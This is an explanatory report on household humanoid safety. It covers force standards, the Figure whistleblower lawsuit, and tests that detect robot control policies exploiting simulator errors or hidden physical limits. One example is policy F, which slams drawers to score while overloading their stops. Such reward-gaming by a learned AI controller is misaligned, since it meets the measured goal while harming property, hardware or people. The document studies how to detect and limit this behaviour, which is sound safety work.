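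The main safety standard for household robots is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. It mainly concerns harm to people but can extend to pets and property, such as a vase. A second edition will replace it and covers service robots in personal and commercial use, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. It was still a final draft in June 2026, and it is unclear whether ISO has published it since.

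ISO 13482:2014, the household standard, relies on the manufacturer's risk assessment and has no table of permitted forces for each part of the body. A manufacturer can borrow the factory figures, but they suit households poorly because they come largely from tests of when pressure began to hurt 100 healthy adults, and the effective masses are those of adult bodies. Neither the factory rules nor ISO 13482:2014 has separate force limits for children or frail older people. ISO's summary of the new edition says it considers physical contact between people and robots but mentions no such limits.

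Adult force limits don't show how much force a child can bear, so a lower calculated force doesn't mean that a child is safer. If a small child's chest had an effective mass of 8 kilograms instead of 40, the collision formula would give a force about 12% lower for the same arm. A child's height adds to the danger, because a three-year-old's face is roughly level with a kitchen worktop. An arm that would hit an adult at the hip, where the limits are fairly high, could hit the child in the face.

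For older people, pain is a doubtful substitute for injury, because a blow that merely hurts a healthy adult might break a brittle bone. Balance is another difficulty. Consider a person of 60 kilograms who is standing with their heels 10 centimetres behind their centre of mass. A steady push on the chest, 1.25 metres above the floor, starts to tip them over at

$$\frac{60 \times 9.81 \times 0.10}{1.25} \approx 47 \text{ newtons}$$

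The factory limit for sustained pressure on the chest is 140 newtons, about three times as much. A healthy adult would take a step back, but someone with a walking frame might fall and end up in hospital, even if the robot stayed within every contact limit.

Research on humanoid safety has not closed this gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

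### The lawsuit against Figure

Public information about how hard a humanoid can hit comes partly from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former principal robotic safety engineer, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots could seriously injure people.

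The complaint describes impact tests on the Figure 02, the model before the one now in home trials. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* quotes the complaint's claim that the impacts were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel estimated that the robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. In a separate incident, a malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) recounts the complaint's allegation that Figure removed one physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

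Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" the claims in court. Gruendel says that Figure cited a change in business direction at the time, a few weeks after giving him a positive review and a raise. The current status of the case is unclear, with no public reports of a ruling or settlement.

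News accounts of the complaint don't give the forces in newtons or the body part used for comparison, so the first claim is hard to interpret. Twenty times the factory limit for the face would be 1,300 newtons, while twenty times the sustained limit for the chest would be 2,800 newtons. By the collision formula, an unpadded arm that hit with twenty times the permitted force would have to move at a twentieth of that speed to comply.

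Gruendel could win without proving that the measurements were right, so a verdict may not settle whether they were. The claims are for retaliation and wrongful termination, and one of the laws involved protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, as the law firm DDG explains in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

The allegations concern how much force the robot could produce and whether Figure limited it adequately. They are not evidence of a simulator exploit, because nobody has publicly linked the impact tests to a policy that found a shortcut in simulation, and the complaint attributes the blow to the refrigerator to a malfunction. If the measurements are right, the Figure 02's motors were strong enough for a physically valid exploit to exceed safe force limits, so any protection would have had to come from the robot's controller,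 its padding or its ability to detect people.

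## Tests that show which kind a policy has found

Five tests help show whether a policy's success depends on a flaw in the simulator and whether the policy will make the robot hit as hard as it can. Four of them run entirely in simulation, so an engineer would normally do those first and then run only the surviving policies on the real robot. Impact tests like those in Gruendel's complaint don't answer either question, because they measure how hard a finished robot can hit.

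### Changing the time step, the solver or the engine

The engineer starts by rerunning the policy, without retraining it, in a slightly different simulator. The simplest change is to shorten the time step while the policy still issues commands at its usual rate. Reward that comes from a numerical error usually changes with the time step, as the simulated spring's false energy did. If the policy slams a drawer in a way that also works on the real robot, the drawer will shut at any step length.

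If the error is proportional to the step length $h$, the return is $R(h) = R_0 + ah$, where $R_0$ is the return with infinitely short steps and $a$ is a constant. Two runs then give an estimate of the return without the error:

$$R_0 = 2R(h/2) - R(h)$$

Suppose a gait scores 950 with 4-millisecond simulation steps and 925 with 2-millisecond steps. If the score changes linearly with step length, the gait would score about 900 as the step length approaches zero, so about 50 of the original 950 points came from the step length.

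Some errors grow when the simulation gets finer. Zhou and colleagues took the can that had flown out of a basket and placed it in 300 resting positions in the basket, with no robot present. PhysX threw it out from 91% of them, at a median speed of 8.8 metres per second. Giving the solver at least three times as many iterations barely changed the share, to 90%, and nearly doubled the median speed, to 16.8 metres per second. A shorter time step would probably have a similar effect, because an engine that removes an overlap in one step must move the object faster if the step is shorter. A large change in either direction when the simulation is made finer is therefore a warning.

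A second physics engine is a stronger test because it may not share the first one's errors. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, used two simulators to evolve whole-body movements for the Nao humanoid. In MuJoCo, with the same shapes, masses and time step, only 5% of Zhou and colleagues' positions threw the can. Stiffer contacts raised the share to 42%, so the result also depends on the second engine's settings.

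Policies can also fail in a second engine without having exploited the first. Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, used the DART engine to train three simulated robots to run, then tested the policies in MuJoCo with added delays of 8 to 50 milliseconds. The policies kept 14% to 39% of their return, even though training had randomized friction, mass and other settings. A drop that large could come from an exploit, the delay or a gait with no margin for error.

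The second engine may be the one at fault. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for industrial robots with its own contact solver. A simulated hand lifted a heavy battery in all 20 attempts with that solver, but in only 1 of 20 and 0 of 20 with two settings of a MuJoCo solver. In one MuJoCo run, the computed motion jumped abruptly and then produced non-finite values. The team had tuned the grasp on its own solver and did not compare either result with a real battery, so the test doesn't show which solver was more accurate.

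Contact is also so sensitive that almost any change can alter a single episode. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the robot's recorded commands with a setting changed from the first step, some failures became successes even though the can had never been thrown. For a cleaner comparison, they kept everything identical until 0.1 seconds before the suspicious event, then limited how fast the engine could push objects apart. With this change, 18 of 21 failures became successes. This method works for a single event such as a flying can, but for a gait that gains a little at every step, an engineer has to compare average returns over many episodes.

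These changes expose a physically valid exploit only if the second simulator includes the limit missing from the first. If neither simulator models gear wear, a gait that breaks the gears will score well in both.

### Auditing energy and contacts

An audit looks for moments when the simulator broke the laws of physics. The simplest check is on energy. Let $E$ be the total mechanical energy of the robot and the objects around it, including energy stored in springs. If nothing else drives them, it can rise in one time step by no more than the work the motors do:

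$$E_{t+1} - E_t \;\le\; \sum_j \tau_j\,\dot q_j\,\Delta t$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the torque of motor $j$ and $\dot q_j$ is the speed of its joint. Friction only lowers the left side, so if the left side repeatedly exceeds the right by more than rounding error, the engine is creating energy.

In the clearest case from Zhou and colleagues, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step. The 10-gram can gained 2.4 joules while no part of the robot was touching it. The jump happened between two camera frames, so a video shows the can flying away but not what launched it.

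Their tool, SimuGuard, published in October 2026, records every physics step and looks for such jumps in three stages. The first marks an object as suspect if it has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step, an acceleration of about nine times gravity. Within the next 240 milliseconds, the object must also travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free for 16 milliseconds or keep colliding violently with its container.

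The second stage removes ordinary drops. An object that has fallen a height $\Delta z$ should be moving at about $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, and the tool keeps the event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times that. For a 10-centimetre drop, the cutoff is about 2.1 metres per second. The third stage removes objects that something else was carrying. If the robot shoves a basket of bread, the basket carries the bread along, so the tool discards the event unless the bread moves at least 1.5 times as fast as the basket.

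Five robotics engineers checked the results by eye. On the task with the can, they judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, and none of 20 deliberately difficult clips that the tool had not flagged. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were real. The tool rarely missed a real event there (one among 200 unflagged episodes), but a person has to review its flags. On RoboDojo, keeping only the flags with deep reported overlaps raised the share of real ones from 30% to 65%, but also discarded 29% of the real events.

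The audit also led Zhou and colleagues to the cause. To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX works with small triangles, and version 5.3.1 discards a triangle as too thin to use when

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}$$

where $ab$ and $ac$ are two of its sides in metres. This cutoff doesn't scale with the objects. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres already falls below it, although it isn't thin at all. The walls of the basket consist of pieces about that small, so the engine sometimes computed a deep overlap between surfaces that were typically 15 millimetres apart. Version 5.4.0 uses a far smaller cutoff, $2^{-46}$. With that one change, all 20 of the false contacts they retested disappeared and 4 genuine ones remained.

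SimuGuard is meant to keep simulator errors from being counted against policies in benchmarks, but it can also show when a policy benefits from one. In five container tasks, the robot policy LingBot-VA had 19 successes in which an object was thrown, some of them because the can landed back in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed these episodes with a gentler push, 10 of the 19 failed. Nobody had trained the policy to throw objects, so these successes were probably luck. An engineer could tell luck from learning by running the audit on copies of a policy saved throughout training. A rising rate of flags would suggest that the policy had learned to cause them.

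This rule can miss an unphysical exploit that doesn't launch anything. Zhou and colleagues needed a separate rule for objects that stayed stuck to an open gripper. It flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, and about half of the flagged clips they checked were real errors. Excess grip also adds no energy, as in the robot that walks diagonally to get 41% more friction. To catch it, the audit would have to compare each contact's sideways force with the friction limit. A physically valid exploit passes all of these checks because it obeys both the simulator's physics and the real world's.

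### Varying the physical parameters

Next, the engineer varies friction, mass, delay and motor strength one at a time and plots the return. If the policy depends on a wrong value, its return will peak at that value. A gait that scores 950 with a friction coefficient of 0.8 but 300 at both 0.7 and 0.9 probably won't work on a real floor. Domain randomization discourages this dependence by varying the parameters during training, but a sweep afterward is still useful because it shows which parameter the policy depends on.

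A sweep can only vary what the simulator contains. Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ again be the return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ under simulator settings $\xi$, and let $z$ be the load at which a real gear breaks. If $z$ appears in none of the simulator's equations, then

$$\frac{\partial J(\theta, \xi)}{\partial z} = 0 \quad \text{for every } \xi$$

The return is the same whether the gear is steel or chalk. Averaging over a million settings of $\xi$ doesn't change this, because the gear's material doesn't affect the return at any setting.

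Motor heat is an example. According to Lee and colleagues, three common benchmarks, LIBERO, RoboCasa365 and ManiSkill3, limit motor torque but keep no internal state for the motors, so they have no temperature to vary. An engineer could randomize the torque limit to imitate a weak, hot motor, but the limit wouldn't depend on how the policy had just used the motor, as it does on a real robot. In simulation, a policy that overheats its shoulder motor would be no more likely to get a weak one than a policy that rests it.

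The sweep can also miss an unphysical exploit if the error is in one of the simulator's equations rather than in a parameter value. In Zhou and colleagues' test of the can, making it ten times heavier hardly changed how often it flew out in PhysX, so an engineer who swept the mass would have concluded that the result was robust.

Yu and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree A1 with motor torque limits drawn from between 15 and 25 newton-metres, but with no limit on motor power. In the test environment, they also limited each motor's power to between 50 and 100 watts. At 75 watts, a joint turning at 10 radians per second can deliver only 7.5 newton-metres, half the lowest torque limit in training. The policy's return averaged 475, compared with 1,282 when the team added the safeguard described below. The test course also had a series of small steps that the training ground lacked, so the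 power limit may not explain all of the difficulty.

Passing a sweep is therefore only weak evidence that a policy has no physically valid exploit, and randomization can even encourage such exploits. The Go1 policies that Ma and colleagues trained with very wide randomization ranges ran well on the real robot but worked its hip motors harder.

### Replaying the policy with a damage model

An engineer can find harm that the original simulator ignores by adding a damage model and replaying the policy. The reward stays the same, so any damage comes from what the policy has already learned. If two policies both close 98% of drawers but one has ten times the damage score, the engineer knows which policy to examine. Like DamageSim, the damage model can score only the kinds of harm that someone included in it.

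The main difficulty is that simulated forces are themselves unreliable. Suppose a 400-gram cup lands on a worktop at 1 metre per second. Stopping it takes an impulse of 0.4 newton-seconds. An engine that stops it in a single step must apply an average force of

$$F = \frac{mv}{\Delta t}$$

which is 100 newtons with a 4-millisecond step and 400 newtons with a 1-millisecond step. If DamageSim's settings are in newtons, the cup would survive the first landing without a scratch and shatter in the second, although nothing about the landing has changed. Engines with soft contacts spread the stop over several steps, but the peak force then depends on the stiffness of the contact, which engineers often choose to keep the simulation stable.

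A damage score can also come entirely from a simulation error. The 10-gram can that jumped to 22 metres per second in one step must have received an average force of about 55 newtons. That exceeds DamageSim's thresholds for both a wineglass and a plate, but the force came from a contact that didn't exist. The teams that trained robots to fall safely had the same problem and had to cap or discard some of the forces their simulators produced.

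Lee and colleagues note that a factory robot may get the same credit for dropping a part into its fixture as for placing it gently. They suggest that impact impulse, approach speed, peak pressure, accumulated slip and sideways force during insertion could distinguish a gentle placement from a drop. They warn that none of these measures predicts damage without a threshold for the particular material, and that their values can depend on the simulation's numerical resolution. They have not compared their contact or motor models with measurements from a physical robot.

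In the cup example, changing the step length changes the force but not the impulse or the approach speed, so those two are more reliable measures. But the same impulse might break the cup on a stone worktop and not on a tablecloth, so an engineer who switches from force to impulse still needs a threshold for each pair of materials. Pressure is harder to measure, because the point contacts in most robot simulators have no area. Lee and colleagues' simulator computes a patch of contact instead, so it can calculate pressure, although the accuracy depends on how finely it divides the surfaces.

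To make a damage score more believable, the engineer can repeat the replay at several step lengths and contact stiffnesses and ignore differences that don't persist. The score should also exclude forces at moments the contact audit flagged. The best check is probably a single physical measurement. For example, the engineer can drop a real cup onto a force plate and adjust the simulated contact until it gives a similar force curve. Even then, the score is more reliable for ranking two policies than for predicting the number of broken cups.

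### Restrained trials on the robot

The last test is to run the policy on the real robot, with a slack safety tether, reduced speed at first, and nobody within reach. The robot's feet must stay on the floor, because a balance policy can thrash if it runs while the robot hangs in the air.

These trials should record more than success. An unphysical exploit usually shows itself as a failed task, but a physically valid one may be visible only in the motor current, the temperature, the contact force or the sound. Current is the easiest to get, since most robots already measure it. Lee and colleagues give the usual conversion to joint torque, here without its calibration errors:

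$$\hat\tau = \eta\, r\, k_t\, i$$

where $i$ is the current, $k_t$ the motor's torque per ampere, $r$ the gear ratio and $\eta$ the efficiency of the gears. With 10 amperes, 0.1 newton-metres per ampere, a ratio of 20 and an efficiency of 0.8, the estimate is 16 newton-metres.

As they point out, friction and springs between the motor and the joint make the true torque differ from this estimate. The estimate is worse during impacts. When a foot hits the ground, the gears carry the load at once, but the current may hardly change before the impact is over. A sensor that reads the current every 10 milliseconds can also miss a 3-millisecond spike. It helps to measure the joint's acceleration too, as Kang and colleagues did. A force plate under the foot or a load cell behind a drawer would measure the impact directly. A microphone or vibration sensor on the gearbox is cheap and may pick up the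 knock of a damaged tooth.

Temperature rises too slowly for a short trial to reach the limit, but the engineer can extrapolate. If the motor warms towards a steady temperature at a rate proportional to the remaining difference, three equally spaced readings $T_0$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are enough:

$$T_\infty = T_0 + \frac{T_1 - T_0}{1 - q}, \qquad q = \frac{T_2 - T_1}{T_1 - T_0}$$

Readings of 25, 31 and 35.8 °C, two minutes apart, give an estimated final temperature of 55 °C. An error of just 0.2 °C in the last reading, making it 36.0 °C, would raise the estimate to 61 °C, so a longer trial with more readings gives a much safer estimate than a short one with three.

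It also helps to run jobs back to back without tidying up in between, as Lee and colleagues do in their simulated factory tasks. Small failure rates add up over a long run: if each job succeeds independently 95% of the time, a robot gets through 20 in a row only 36% of the time, compared with 82% if each succeeds 99% of the time. Repeated jobs also let heat build up. But a few hours of trials will miss fatigue that takes years to develop, and an unphysical exploit that appears only after a rare stumble.

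### Learning where the simulator is accurate

Besides testing a single policy, a handful of real trials can be used to learn which simulated behaviours to trust. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed this method, the *transferability approach*, in the early 2010s. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) explain it in *Crossing the Reality Gap* with a small four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. They optimised the gait in simulation ten times, scoring it by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. The best gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation but 411 on the real robot.

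Each gait was set by only two numbers, so 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation were enough to map nearly every possible gait. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had a single important peak. One of the simulated peaks, in a corner of the map, consisted of gaits that hardly moved the real robot. But many other gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the real robot, and looked much the same in both.

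The approach therefore adds a second score, *transferability*, which measures how closely a gait's real path matches its simulated one. Nobody can afford 5,500 real trials for each new task, so a program predicts this score from a few. To predict it for a gait $x$, the program averages the measured scores $t_i$ of the gaits it has tried, and gives more weight to similar ones:

$$\hat t(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, t_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{d(x, x_i)^p}$$

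$d$ is the difference between two gaits in simulated distance, average body height and final heading, and $p$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that difference grows. An evolutionary algorithm searches for gaits that score well on both distance and predicted transferability. Every 20 generations, it tests the most unusual gait on the real robot and updates the prediction, so a run of 200 generations needs only about ten real trials.

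The gaits it found covered nearly the same distance in reality as in simulation, and went further on the real robot than gaits from any of the alternatives. The alternatives included optimising directly on the robot with 20 trials, and adjusting the best simulated gait with ten further steps on the hardware. The method did not find the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres. Its gaits were somewhat slower, but the simulator predicted them well.

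Mouret and colleagues argue that learning where a simulator fails is easier than learning the physics it lacks. A program that learned to predict real distances from scratch would have to learn the mechanics of jointed bodies from ten trials. It may need only a simple rule to predict that a gait won't transfer to the real robot, for example that gaits above a certain frequency fail, or that a robot whose body rises too high in simulation has bounced off the floor unrealistically.

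The transferability approach predicts how closely a robot's real path will match its simulated path, so it targets unphysical exploits and does nothing against physically valid ones. If a robot stamps so hard that it is slowly breaking its ankle, its real path will still match the simulated one and earn a top transferability score. The search may even favour stamping, because it rejects competing exploits that fail on hardware. An engineer could train the same kind of predictor on measured motor temperature or gear load, but it would cover only the limits that somebody has thought to measure.

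Later work applied the approach to larger problems. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used it to build a collection of walking gaits in one run, and *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, by Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, used it for the DARwIn-OP humanoid. SPiDR (2025) has a related aim, but it penalizes disagreement between randomized simulators and doesn't need a real trial for every update. The penalty won't detect an error that all the simulators share, though a real trial can expose it.

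### Switching to a cautious policy

Hardware trials are risky if the policy may fail, so Yu and colleagues designed *Protective Policy Transfer* to limit the number of falls. They train one policy for the task and another that only keeps the robot safe, usually by bringing it to a stable stance. A third network estimates how safe the robot would be if it took one more step with the task policy and then switched to the protective one. The robot switches to the protective policy when this estimate falls below one threshold and returns to the task policy when the estimate rises above a second, higher threshold. With a single threshold, the robot tended to flip back and forth between the policies.

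In a new environment, the robot begins with the protective policy alone. After each trial, the program lowers the first threshold a little, which gives the task policy more control, until the robot falls or loses its balance. The program then lowers the second threshold in the same way until the next failure, and keeps the best settings it found. The procedure therefore allows at most two unsafe trials. The table shows average returns in the new environments. The numbers in brackets are the failed trials in a more thorough search.

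| Simulated robot | Randomization alone | Protective Policy Transfer | Thorough search of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 402 | 1,701 | 2,093 (7) |
| HalfCheetah | 290 | 1,402 | 1,537 (9.2) |
| Walker2D | 1,000 | 1,656 | 1,947 (9.3) |
| Unitree A1 | 475 | 1,282 | 1,616 (10.3) |

The method works because protective policies transfer better than fast ones. When the first three robots were switched from one physics engine to another, their protective policies kept 94% to 99% of their return. All of these tests took place in simulation, so they don't show how often a real robot would fall.

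For these robots, "unsafe" meant falling or losing balance, so a policy that walks steadily while it overheats a knee never triggers the switch. Adding motor temperature or joint load to the definition of safety would help if the training simulator models them. The humanoid safe-stop and falling methods of 2025 and 2026 also hand control to a protective policy, and some have run on real robots, but they respond mainly to a loss of balance.

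### Two invented policies in the five tests

| Test | Unphysical exploit | Physically valid exploit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the step, solver or engine | Return usually changes sharply | Return stays about the same | Fragile but honest policies also fail |
| Audit energy and contacts | Often flagged | Passes | Many false alarms; misses excess grip |
| Vary physical parameters | Exposed if it depends on a wrong value | Passes unless the limit has a parameter | Misses errors in the equations |
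| Replay with a damage model | Score may be meaningless | Exposed if the model includes the harm | Simulated forces are unreliable |
| Restrained hardware trials | Usually fails the task | Completes it, with high readings | Misses rare triggers and slow wear |

Suppose a home robot has learned two ways to shut a 3-kilogram drawer in simulation. Policy E presses its palm into the drawer front until the two overlap, and the physics engine's corrective push shoots the drawer shut. Policy F slams the drawer. Both policies close 98 of 100 simulated drawers, and both bring the drawer to its stop at 2 metres per second, with 6 joules of energy.

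In a second physics engine, policy E closes 12 drawers and policy F closes 97. In the energy audit, F's motors did 7 joules of work on each drawer, of which friction took 1. E's motors did only half a joule, less than friction takes, so the first engine supplied the rest of the energy. Varying the drawer's mass and friction by 30% makes little difference to either policy, just as making the can heavier did not stop it flying out of the basket.

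The damage model gives both policies the same alarming result at the end of the drawer's travel. The engine stops the drawer within one 4-millisecond step, which takes 1,500 newtons. With a 2-millisecond step, the force doubles, so the engineer can't use either number. The impact speed is 2 metres per second with either step, which is a good reason to measure F's impacts on a real drawer.

On the tethered robot, E pushes on the drawer front until its motor current reaches the limit, but the drawer barely moves. F shuts all 20 drawers in the trial. A load cell behind the drawer records an average of about 1,200 newtons during each impact, as expected when a stop absorbs 6 joules while giving by 5 millimetres. If the drawer's maker rates that stop for 500 newtons, F has found a physically valid exploit, because it has shut every drawer so far but overloads the stop.

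## Which kind is more dangerous in a home

Of the two drawer policies, only F is likely to reach a customer, because E fails on the first real drawer. Ordinary testing removes most unphysical exploits in this way but lets physically valid ones through, so physically valid exploits are probably more dangerous in most homes. Heavy two-legged robots are the main exception, since one fall can injure someone badly.

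### What task tests let through

If a flaw, such as the bad stumble recovery on the stairs, makes the robot fail a fraction $q$ of task tests, the probability that $n$ tests all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. For a physically valid exploit, $q$ is 0 because the robot does the task, so task tests never detect it.

| Flaw | $q$ | Survives 10 tests | Survives 100 tests | Survives 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
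| Unphysical exploit in the normal gait | 0.5 | 0.001 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Unphysical exploit with a rare trigger | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Physically valid exploit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose training produces 200 flawed policies, 100 with unphysical exploits and 100 with physically valid ones, and 5 of the unphysical exploits have the rare trigger. After 100 tests of every policy, about 4.5 of the unphysical exploits remain, along with all 100 physically valid ones. The physically valid share has risen from 50% to 96%. These proportions are invented, and nobody has counted how often training finds each kind, but the share rises whatever the starting numbers.

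The result changes if engineers measure force. F does damage at every repetition, so one trial with a load cell is enough to expose it.

Harm to people is harder to catch in early trials because engineers sensibly keep everyone out of the robot's reach. If a policy moves the robot through space where a person might be, it won't hit anyone during the trial, and the problem can go unnoticed.

### One policy in thousands of homes

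A manufacturer can copy one trained policy onto every robot of the same model, so a flaw that passes testing can reach every customer. Self-driving cars already have this problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because a software glitch made them ignore road-closure signs, according to The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026).

Household robots also repeat their movements many times a day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. A slammed drawer wouldn't count as a mistake, because the drawer is shut. If robots in 10,000 homes ran policy F and each closed 20 drawers a day, they would slam 200,000 drawers a day without failing a task.

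Copying a policy to many robots also multiplies the failures from rare unphysical exploits. If each robot in the same fleet attempted 20 tasks a day, and a flaw caused a failure once in 1,000 attempts, the fleet would fail about 200 times on the first day. If the robots were heavy bipeds that fell each time, and one fall in 50 hit someone, about four people would be hit that day. A company can reduce this risk by starting with 100 robots. It would then see about two falls a day and could withdraw the policy before selling more robots.

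Starting with only a few robots helps much less against wear, which may take months to break anything. By the time the first joints failed, other robots of the same age would have used up much of their joints' life. A software update can correct a gait that makes robots fall but can't restore a worn tendon.

### Rare triggers and heavy falls

The case for worrying more about unphysical exploits rests on the few that survive testing. For a flaw with trigger rate $q$, the expected number of failures per household task, allowing for the chance that testing catches the flaw first, is

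$$q\,(1-q)^n$$

Testing usually catches a common trigger, and a very rare one seldom causes a failure afterwards. Expected failures are highest between these extremes, when the trigger's probability per task is $q = 1/(n+1)$ after $n$ tests. For 100 tests, that is about once in 100 tasks, which gives 0.0037 expected failures per task, or 27 a year for a robot that does 20 tasks a day. With the same number of tests, a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 tasks gives about 7 a year. After 3,000 tests, the worst trigger rate gives about 0.9 failures a year.

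More testing therefore lowers the upper limit on how often any one unphysical exploit can be expected to fail in homes. Task tests can't do this for a physically valid exploit, however many are run. Even for unphysical exploits, the limit is valid only if the tests include the conditions found in homes and engineers investigate every failure. Figure's robots failed 44% of their attempts in home trials, so an additional failure caused by a simulator error would have been hard to notice. Unphysical exploits should become easier to notice as robots get more reliable.

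Severity is the better argument on this side. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to the Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warns in the article that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". A 90-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up would release nearly 800 joules in falling to the floor. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) notes that a humanoid's fall particularly endangers people with limited mobility, and they are among the people most likely to want a robot's help. By comparison, a gearbox that wears out over a year seems to be only a repair problem.

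On a legged robot, however, wear can cause the same fall. Suppose a policy stamps on every stair. Each impact wears the teeth of the ankle gears, and the joint develops slack. The policy learned to balance on a tight joint, so its corrections now take effect slightly late. For months, this harms only the robot. Eventually a gear tooth breaks as the robot puts its weight on that foot, and the robot falls down the stairs. The fall may break a banister and injure anyone standing below.

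No published incident clearly happened this way. According to Mint, the leg of Unitree's H2-X detached as a result of the stumble, so the damage may have been an effect of the fall rather than its cause.

Manufacturers can also make falls less severe. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). If kneeling lowered a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, a fall would release about 340 joules instead of 620. But when an exploit has just failed, the robot may not see the person in time, or its controller may not be working well enough to kneel.

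### Expected harm for four kinds of robot

A rough comparison multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{chance of reaching the home} \times \text{frequency} \times \text{severity}$$

This estimate uses simple, assumed inputs. Each robot does 20 tasks a day, or 7,300 a year. The manufacturer runs 100 task tests and doesn't measure force, heat or wear. As before, 5% of unphysical exploits have a 1-in-1,000 trigger, and these have a 90% chance of passing all 100 tests. The chance that an unphysical exploit reaches the home is therefore 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. Once there, it fails 7.3 times a year, so the expected number of failures is 0.33 a year. One failure in 50 hits a person.

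The physically valid exploit always reaches the home. It is a hard movement, such as slamming a drawer or ramming a chair leg, that the robot makes 10 times a day. One in 10,000 of these movements hits or pinches somebody, or 0.365 a year. The next table gives the assumed severities in dollars.

| Robot | One failed movement: machine / property | Failed movement hits a person | A year of hard movements: machine / property | Hard movement hits a person |
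|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy biped, 70 kg | 1,000 / 500 | 100,000 | 2,000 / 200 | 1,000 |
| Light, soft humanoid, 30 kg | 300 / 100 | 5,000 | 1,500 / 200 | 1,000 |
| Arm on a wheeled base | 100 / 100 | 1,000 | 500 / 200 | 1,000 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1 / 1 | 10 | 50 / 10 | 10 |

When a movement fails, the humanoids fall, the wheeled arm lurches or drops something, and the vacuum cleaner gets stuck. Multiplying all the factors together gives the expected harm per robot per year for each exploit found in training.

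| Robot | Unphysical: machine / property / people | Total | Physically valid: machine / property / people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy biped | 330 / 165 / 660 | 1,155 | 2,000 / 200 / 365 | 2,565 |
| Light, soft humanoid | 99 / 33 / 33 | 165 | 1,500 / 200 / 365 | 2,065 |
| Arm on a wheeled base | 33 / 33 / 7 | 73 | 500 / 200 / 365 | 1,065 |
| Vacuum cleaner | All under 1 | About 1 | 50 / 10 / 4 | 64 |

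On these assumptions, the physically valid exploit does more total harm on all four robots, but most of that harm is to the robot itself. If we count only harm to people, the unphysical exploit is worse on the heavy biped, at $660 a year compared with $365, because a fall costs a hundred times as much as a pinched hand.

That ranking is fragile. It reverses if a fall onto someone costs less than about $55,000, or if fewer than 2.8% of unphysical exploits have the rare trigger. Wear can also reverse it, because the $365 doesn't include falls caused by a worn joint. One such fall every seven years, with the same chance of hitting someone, would make the physically valid exploit as harmful to people as the unphysical one.

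For the light humanoid, the physically valid exploit is about 11 times worse for people. If the robot's fall broke a frail resident's hip and the injury cost more than about $55,000, while the hard movements still caused only $1,000 bruises, the unphysical exploit would be worse here too. If frailty made both kinds of injury ten times as costly, the ranking would not change.

Measuring force, heat and wear before sale has the largest effect. If the manufacturer caught 55% of physically valid exploits this way, the two totals for the heavy biped would be about equal. The manufacturer would have to catch 92% to 93% for the light humanoid and the wheeled arm, and about 99% for the vacuum cleaner. The more thoroughly a company makes these measurements, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from rare failures.

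The comparison also assumes that training finds both kinds of exploit equally often. On the heavy biped, unphysical exploits would do more total harm than the other kind if training found them more than 2.2 times as often, which is quite possible. The ratio would have to exceed about 13 on the light humanoid and about 15 on the wheeled arm.

If the trigger occurred once in 100 tasks, the worst rate after 100 tests, the figures in the unphysical column would quadruple and the heavy biped's total would be about $4,700. But a robot with that flaw would fall more than once a week. Its owner would probably stop using it long before the year ended, while the owner of a robot that slams drawers has less reason to return it.

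Robots without legs avoid most of the severe harm. In a New Hampshire home that AP visited, where one resident has dementia and the other uses a wheelchair, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm, the Stretch 4, is used several times a day. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots with arms, told the Wall Street Journal that they move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. Limits on speed and grip strength reduce the harm from both kinds of exploit, as long as the robot's controller enforces them whatever the policy commands.

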